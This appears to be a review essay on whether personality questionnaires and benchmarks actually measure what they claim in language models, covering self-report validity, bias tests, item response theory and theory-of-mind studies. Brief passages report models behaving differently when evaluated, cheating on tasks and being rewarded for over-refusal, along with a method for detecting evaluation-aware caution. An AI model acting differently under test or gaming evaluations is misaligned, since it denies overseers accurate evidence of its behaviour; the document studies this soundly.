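People and language-model judges rated replies to 20 ordinary user requests, each of which every model answered five times. The table shows the correlations across the 25 models for each of the questionnaire's five factors.

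| Factor | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and language-model judges | Human ratings and judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | −.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | −.14 | −.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | .10 | −.11 | .55 |
| Verbosity | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | .09 | .13 | .51 |

The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was .09, with a 95% confidence interval from −.07 to .18. Unreliable human ratings can't explain this. For guardedness (caution and a readiness to refuse), the ratings had a reliability of .62 and the self-reports .94, so the correlation could have been as high as √(.62 × .94), or about .76. The observed correlation was slightly negative. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, scored far below the average model on self-reported guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average.

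A model may have no way of knowing what counts as guarded. People compare themselves with others they know, but a model rating how often it refuses unclear requests may know little about how often other models refuse them. Contreras suggests another explanation, that post-training teaches models to describe themselves as careful regardless of how careful they are.

Verbosity was a partial exception. Self-reported verbosity correlated .40 with human ratings, which is fairly high given how unreliable those ratings were, but with 25 models the confidence interval runs from −.18 to .70. Self-reported verbosity correlated only .12 with the number of words a model wrote.

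The responsiveness results show a risk of using language models as judges. Self-reported responsiveness correlated .53 with the model judges' ratings but only .18 with people's ratings, so a researcher without human raters would have concluded that the self-reports were reasonably valid. The difference was only just significant (p = .04), and Contreras treats it as suggestive. It remained after controlling for the length and formatting of the replies, so the self-reports and the judges' ratings may both reflect an idea of a good assistant that is common to models but only partly shared by people.

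The study used only twenty requests, four for each factor, and a larger set might reveal a stronger relation between self-reports and behaviour. But the earlier failures can't be blamed on unsuitable questions alone, because self-reports predicted behaviour badly here even though the questions suited chatbots.

### Scenarios, free text and word associations

Another way to improve a test is to have models choose what to do in a described situation instead of describing themselves. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?* (Lee et al., 2024) introduced a test of this kind, called TRAIT. An item might describe a friend who cancels dinner at the last minute and offer four possible replies. TRAIT had a lower refusal rate, a higher validity score and better average reliability than each of three human questionnaires and one test made for models.

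A choice in a scenario is closer to behaviour than a rating of "I am forgiving", but it is still an answer to a multiple-choice question. It can also disagree with the model's self-description. Contreras cites a case in which Mixtral 8x7B scored 2 out of 5 for extraversion on a questionnaire and 5 out of 5 in a scenario. In Contreras's own data, the ranking of the 25 models on scenario items was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements (r = −.07), even though both were written for the same kinds of behaviour. At least one of the two formats must measure those behaviours poorly, and we can't assume that it is the direct statements.

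In 2025, Ye and colleagues instead used a language model to infer values from free text. This avoids rating scales and fixed options, and researchers can apply it to the kind of answers that users actually receive. But a reply may express the values of the user or of a character in a story, so the method has to separate these from the model's own. People also need to check the judgements of the language model that infers the values, as Contreras's results for responsiveness illustrate.

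The Core Sentiment Inventory, the test based on neutral words, has the strongest reported link to other behaviour. Its scores correlated above .85 with the sentiment of text that the models wrote, a far stronger link than any of the questionnaires showed. This is good evidence that the inventory predicts how positive a model's writing will be. But both measures concern the emotional tone of words, so they are more similar than a questionnaire and a card game, and Campbell and Fiske would regard their agreement as closer to reliability than to validity.

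### Does the test still measure what its name says?

The Core Sentiment Inventory predicts well partly because it measures something narrow. If researchers called the same score "optimism", readers would also expect a high-scoring model to overestimate a business plan's chances of success. A correlation with cheerful writing doesn't support that expectation, since a model could write a cheerful story and still give a realistic forecast.

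The names of scales can mislead even when a test is made for models. In Contreras's questionnaire, a model that scores high on deference keeps to the task and withholds its own judgement, which isn't the same as giving in to a user who is wrong. A high verbosity score mostly means that the model adds disclaimers, introductions and offers of further help, so a model with a low score may not give shorter answers.

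Sühr and colleagues propose a demanding rule for tests named after human traits. A test of "machine intelligence", for example, should correlate strongly with indicators of human intelligence. Correlations with other tests of machine intelligence aren't enough, because all of them could be measuring something else, such as the amount of computation used in training. Even a claim to measure a computational analog of a human trait would need evidence that the score plays a role similar to that of the trait in humans.

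A more accurate name for a questionnaire that doesn't predict behaviour would be "self-described guardedness" or "self-described boldness". Contreras recommends using the questionnaire to study how training shapes models' self-descriptions, and judging the models' caution or helpfulness from rated samples of behaviour. Sampling behaviour needn't require more responses from the models. Contreras collected about 258,000 questionnaire answers, including those to a Big Five inventory, but only 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. People had to rate some of those replies, which is slow and costs money, but their ratings directly measured how guarded the models seemed to readers.

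## Reasoning and theory of mind as measured by benchmarks

Ability tests differ from personality tests because their items have right answers, so an arithmetic answer can be scored without the judgment needed to rate how guarded a chatbot's reply is. A model that scores 4 out of 5 for agreeableness may just prefer high numbers, but a model that solves 80% of a set of arithmetic problems can solve most of those problems, at least under the test's conditions. An ability score is therefore always informative, but possibly not about the ability in the benchmark's name, because a model can get an item right or wrong for reasons that have little to do with that ability.

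Benchmark answer keys also contain errors. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford estimate that up to one in twenty benchmark items are invalid, according to Stanford HAI's *Squashing Fantastic Bugs*.

### Competence and performance

Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, propose that a model has the capability to do a task if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". The word "reliably" excludes success by luck, since a model that guesses on four-option questions gets about a quarter right without having the capability.

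The condition about trying separates competence, what a subject can do, from performance, what it does on a particular occasion. A pianist with cold hands may play a piece badly and still be able to play it well.

It is less clear what trying means for a language model. A model may refuse a chemistry question that it could answer, or write its answer in a format that the scoring program can't read. Lin cites research in which trivial changes to the prompt, such as extra spaces or a different order of examples, shifted accuracy by up to 76 percentage points. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the highest of those scores is probably the best guide to what the model can do, provided the prompt gave no hints. The average is a better guide to what users will get.

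Performance can also exceed competence. A model may have memorised the answers, or it may cheat, as in some of METR's runs.

### How researchers build benchmarks

In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. They narrowed down 46,114 papers with a keyword search and a language model, then had 29 experts read those that remained.

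Most of the papers (78.2%) defined what their benchmarks were meant to measure, but almost half of the definitions were contested. "Harmlessness", for example, has no agreed meaning. In 61.2% of the papers, the target combined several abilities, so two models could get the same score with different strengths.

A benchmark's items are a sample of all the items its developers could have used, so it matters how they chose them. In 12.3% of cases they took data that was easy to get, and in another 27.0% they did so for some of the items. Only 17.1% used any random sampling. Bean and colleagues give the example of a maths exam that students take without calculators. The examiners choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on the exam doesn't predict how well it will handle larger numbers.

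About half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. The standard for evidence was low, since it could be the developers' own suggestion that their design captured users' intentions better. Only 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare models.

These percentages are approximate. Two reviewers independently read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement was .52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

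Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations and apply them to GSM8K, a widely used set of maths word problems for schoolchildren.

| Recommendation | How GSM8K does |
|---|---|
| Define the phenomenon | It describes both the problems and the "informal reasoning" they are meant to probe, but doesn't separate reasoning from reading comprehension |
| Measure only that phenomenon | Slips in arithmetic can lower the score; the developers gave their own model a calculator but didn't build one into the benchmark |
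| Use representative items | Writers worked from varied prompts and people checked the results, but there are no reworded versions |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | The developers wrote new problems, so this doesn't arise |
| Prepare for contamination | There is no secret set of items, and models do worse on similar new problems |
| Compare models statistically | The developers report several runs with standard deviations |
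| Analyse the errors | They didn't, though later researchers did |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | They explain how it improves on older maths sets, but not how maths problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

They conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid test of school maths. They are more cautious about treating the score as a measure of logical reasoning, which is a much broader claim.

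### A bias test that rewards careful reading

The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ) tests whether models rely on social stereotypes. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together, and asks who is strong. The options are "John", "Maria" and "Not answerable". "Not answerable" is correct because the passage doesn't give enough information.

According to the Italian technology site TecnoAndroid, Koyejo and Truong object that a biased model will pass if it notices that the passage doesn't settle the question and chooses the neutral answer, while an unbiased model that misreads the question will fail. Suppose model A notices this 95% of the time and otherwise picks the stereotyped answer. Model B notices it only 70% of the time and otherwise picks one of the two people at random. A scores 95% and B scores 70%, although only A is biased.

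The bias shows up in which wrong answers a model gives, which accuracy doesn't measure. BBQ has a separate bias score, but developers report it less often. Accuracy is still somewhat related to bias, since a strong stereotype might lead a model to answer when it shouldn't.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of ability and safety and compared how the benchmarks ranked the models. The ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to those of reasoning benchmarks than to those of other bias benchmarks, which we would not expect if BBQ accuracy measured bias. Ignoring the sign, its average correlation with reasoning benchmarks was .15 higher than with bias benchmarks (95% confidence interval .07 to .23). BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that developers report for a new commercial model, so this leaves a large gap in the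 evidence about bias in those models.

In DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, a model is given details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, and predicts whether that person earns more than $50,000 a year. It scores worse if it predicts high incomes more often for one group than for another. A model with more knowledge of real inequality may therefore score worse. Consistent with this, the test's rankings correlated negatively with those of knowledge benchmarks, and more strongly than with those of other bias benchmarks.

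Desai and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in these comparisons. General ability seems to affect scores on many benchmarks, while bias benchmarks often correlate weakly with one another. Almost any test that better models pass more often could therefore look like a test of reasoning. The BBQ result is good evidence that general ability strongly affects the score, but weaker evidence that reasoning in particular does.

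Their data give little reason to separate reasoning from knowledge. They predicted models' answers to individual items on pairs of benchmarks, using either one ability for both benchmarks or a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions on a scale where .5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Separate abilities raised the score by .011 when one benchmark tested reasoning and the other knowledge, and by .016 when both tested reasoning. On average, two reasoning benchmarks differed from each other at least as much as a reasoning benchmark differed from a knowledge one.

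The scoring method also affected the results. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, those that used a language model as the judge tended to rank models similarly. After the researchers controlled for this, benchmarks of the same concept agreed no more than benchmarks of different concepts. When they divided the scoring formats more finely, sharing a concept did increase agreement, but only half as much as sharing a format. Campbell and Fiske designed their matrix to detect this shared-method problem. The findings held for models released both before and after October 2024, so they aren't limited to older models.

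### Which abilities a question draws on

A single benchmark may contain questions that draw on different abilities. Item response theory, a branch of psychometrics, offers a way to examine them one at a time. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, use a common version, in which the probability that a model passes an item is

P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

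Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of passing. The discrimination, a, is how sharply the chance of passing rises with ability. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty has a 62% chance of passing an item with a discrimination of 0.5, and an 88% chance if the discrimination is 2.

Multidimensional item response theory allows an item to draw on several abilities. With two abilities, the usual formula is

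P = σ(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ − d),

where d makes the item harder for everyone. Suppose that θ₁ is safety and θ₂ is reasoning, and that an item from a safety benchmark has a₁ = 0.2, a₂ = 1.5 and d = 0. A safe model that reasons poorly (θ₁ = 2, θ₂ = −1) has a 25% chance of passing. An unsafe model that reasons well (θ₁ = −1, θ₂ = 2) has a 94% chance. The item is in a safety test but mostly measures reasoning.

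*BenchMIRT*, which the Allen Institute for AI released in September 2026, looks for such items. The researchers used the results of 100 models on more than 34,000 questions from 16 benchmarks, six for general reasoning and ten for safety, without specifying in the program what each benchmark was supposed to measure. The program found two main dimensions, which the researchers named safety and general reasoning, and found the same two each time they repeated the analysis.

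| Questions | What they test | Which dimension they follow |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | Reliance on stereotypes | Mostly reasoning |
| WMDP | Dangerous knowledge of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity; failing to provide it counts as success | Mostly reasoning, but in reverse, since better reasoners score lower |
| HarmBench, standard and contextual | Harmful requests, such as writing a phishing email | Mostly safety |
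| HarmBench, copyright | Requests for material such as song lyrics | Much less related to safety |
| WildJailbreak, harmful | Attempts to get round a model's safeguards | Mostly safety |
| WildJailbreak, benign | Harmless requests that a model shouldn't refuse | Mostly reasoning |

A weak model that has learned no biology gets a good score on WMDP, and it may well be harmless. But the score gives no reason to expect that the model would withhold dangerous knowledge if it had any.

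We would expect roughly these two dimensions from a collection of reasoning and safety benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that safety is a single thing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues analysed only safety benchmarks, eight in total, using 134 models. They found three factors: how strictly a model refuses, how truthful it is, and how it handles harm that depends on context. The three factors together explained 77% of the variance, compared with 47% for a single factor.

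Scores on two tests of refusing harmful requests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated .89. Both correlated negatively, between −.67 and −.77, with a test of answering harmless requests. A developer who averages all the scores may therefore reward a model for refusing nearly everything.

A second Stanford study, *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found mainly one dimension, in that models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused others. It used only harmful requests, in ten languages, and the number of dimensions probably depends on which tests researchers include. The study's main aim was to break down a single failure rate, using an equation that separates a model's robustness from the difficulty of the prompt, the general difficulty of the language, and any extra difficulty of one prompt in one language, which may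 come from a bad translation. Of the 61 combinations of model and settings, 22 failed most often in English, although researchers had expected safety to be worst in languages with little training data.

Researchers choose names such as "safety" and "refusal strictness" after seeing which items group together statistically. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues point out that the names they use summarise statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated constructs.

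The estimates for individual items are also less certain than they look. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) note in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that benchmark data often differs from the data statisticians developed these methods for. Tests for people usually have thousands of test-takers, while Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 models and about 5,000 items. They split the models into two halves and picked the 25 items from one benchmark that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. A statistical correction raised this to 68%.

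Item response theory can also help detect when a model behaves differently because it is taking a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues instructed models to be as cautious as possible during an evaluation, either on every item or only on some. Caution on only some items produced an unlikely pattern, in which a model failed easy items but passed hard ones. The method flagged at least 80% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 10%. A model that was cautious on every item mostly looked like a safer model, and the method caught only 35% of those runs. Adding a comparison with the model's earlier scores raised detection to at least 94% for both kinds. Models trained to hide what they are doing might be harder to catch.

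### One general ability, or more training?

Models rank similarly on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks, which fits the general factor that researchers have found across models. In one analysis of 156 models, such a factor explained 75% of the variance. A general factor could reflect something like general intelligence, or large differences in how much training the models have had.

In a group of children aged six to sixteen, those with larger vocabularies will also tend to run faster, because vocabulary and running speed both improve with age. Most of that correlation would disappear among children who are all ten. Psychologists avoid this problem by comparing people of the same age, but a typical set of language models includes some with far more parameters and training than others.

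A textbook from the Stanford AIMS Lab cites a finding by Truong and colleagues that a model's estimated ability rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the computation used to train it. Suppose that two benchmarks, A and B, correlate .75 with each other, and that each correlates .85 with this measure of scale, S. The correlation that remains among models of equal scale is

(r(AB) − r(AS)·r(BS)) / √((1 − r(AS)²)(1 − r(BS)²)) = (.75 − .7225) / .2775 = .10.

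In this invented example, scale accounts for nearly all of the relation. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* similarly criticises ordinary factor models for ignoring the known effects of scale and so confusing a language model's size with its capability. Its method includes both scale and measurement error, and it outperformed factor models and scaling laws on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from the same leaderboard and warned that total scores contain substantial noise.

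A general factor produced by scale can still reflect real differences in ability. Most sixteen-year-olds know more words and run faster than six-year-olds, and a model with more training may likewise be better at both reasoning and recalling facts. But being better at both gives us no reason to think that the model uses the same ability for both. Better evidence of a shared ability would be a correlation that persists among models of the same scale, along with experiments in which training on one kind of task improves the other.

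### Stories about what other people believe

Theory of mind is the ability to track other people's mental states. In the best-known test, a character puts something in a box and leaves the room, and someone else moves it to a cupboard. The test-taker has to say where the first character will look for it. The right answer is the box, because the character falsely believes it is still there.

Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave a false-belief test and four other tests to GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and LLaMA2-70B in 2023. Each model took each test in 15 separate conversations. All three models and the human participants did almost perfectly on the false-belief test, even with newly written stories.

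The test of faux pas, or social blunders, gave stranger results. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains in her new house. Her friend Lisa visits, calls the curtains horrible and says she hopes Jill will replace them. The key question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. The right answer is no, as it is for every story in the test.

Judged by scores alone, LLaMA2-70B understood social blunders best of the three models, although it was the weakest on the other tests. It got everything right in all but one run and scored higher than people. GPT-4 scored lower than people, and GPT-3.5 got nearly every story wrong.

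The researchers then wrote six new stories, each in three versions. The speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know the relevant fact, suggested that they did, or gave no clue. The researchers asked whether it was more likely that the speaker knew or didn't know. People and GPT-4 changed their answers to fit the remark. LLaMA2-70B chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance than when it gave no clue, but its answers were about the same when the remark suggested knowledge as when it gave no clue. Its perfect score therefore seems to have come largely from a habit of attributing ignorance. The model also answered that somebody had said something inappropriate in every story, including those in which nobody had.

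A test in which the answer is always "no" has the same flaw as a questionnaire without reverse-keyed items.

GPT-4's errors had a different cause. It nearly always answered that the story didn't give enough information. When Strachan and colleagues asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. They describe this as a gap between competence and performance, in which the model can make the inference but doesn't commit to an answer. On Harding and Sharadin's account, GPT-4 probably has the capability too, since it succeeded reliably when asked for a best guess.

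It's debatable whether GPT-4's original answer was wrong, because the story never states what Lisa knew. The same caution about unstated facts could make a model look unbiased on BBQ, which rewards it, and socially inept on the faux pas test, which penalises it.

Michal Kosinski concluded that language models did about as well as nine-year-old children on theory-of-mind tasks. In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, Ullman (2023) replied by making small changes to the stories that kept the principle of each task, and found that models then failed. For example, a character who can see into a transparent container should have no false belief about what is inside. A model that still attributes a false belief to the character may have learned how such stories usually go.

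Strachan and colleagues confirmed that the GPT models did badly on altered stories, but the 757 people they gave the same stories to also failed on half of the alterations. Failing some altered stories is therefore weak evidence that a test-taker lacks theory of mind.

*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen, 2024) changes the transparent-container story step by step to find out where models go wrong. It finds that models often don't infer that someone who sees a transparent container will recognise its contents. A model that misses this fact about transparency might still reason correctly about the character's beliefs if told.

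These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do. Repeating them on current models wouldn't settle the question either, because Strachan and colleagues put their new stories online, and later models may have seen them in training. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) raises the same problem for GPT-4, whose training data probably included many of the older tests.

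Some newer tests require the model to use its understanding of other people. *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?* (2025) uses a persuasion task with several steps. To persuade someone, it helps to find out what they believe and want before choosing what to tell them. A model that attributes ignorance out of habit would do poorly. But persuasion also takes planning and fluent writing, so a good score could again have more than one explanation.

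### Is a good ranking enough?

Some of these problems matter less if we use a benchmark only to rank models. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a book on benchmarks, calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning" in Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). Hardt thinks they have serious faults but have driven progress anyway. In 2012, a neural network beat other programs by a wide margin at classifying pictures in the ImageNet benchmark, which set off the boom in deep learning. Researchers could tell which program was better without agreeing on what it means to see.

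*Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes claims about a criterion from claims about a construct. If an insurer wants a model to process insurance claims, the criterion is the share that the model handles correctly, and a "reasoning" benchmark only has to predict that share.

Desai and colleagues' findings support this defence for ability benchmarks. Reasoning and knowledge benchmarks rank models similarly, so it may not matter much which one a buyer uses. The Epoch Capabilities Index goes further and puts about 40 benchmarks on one scale, according to an online summary of *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*.

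The defence is much weaker for safety. Desai and colleagues found that two bias benchmarks, or two refusal benchmarks, often gave unrelated or even opposite rankings. A developer could choose whichever benchmark made its model look best. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) argues that the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm and that we shouldn't expect them to agree, so their disagreement doesn't mean they are badly made. But then a high rank on one benchmark is weak evidence about other harms.

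Rankings also go out of date. Quanta Magazine writes that new benchmarks for models such as GPT-6 Astra appear and are solved "with clockwork regularity". Desai and colleagues had to drop four of their 56 benchmarks because the best models scored barely higher than the average model.

Even a stable ranking can't be relied on for prediction without evidence from outside the benchmarks. Koyejo and Truong stress that a score is a forecast of how a model will behave in real use, and that comparing benchmarks only with one another can't show whether the forecast is right. The insurance company could check by giving several models a few hundred old claims and seeing whether the models that rank highest on the benchmark make the fewest mistakes.
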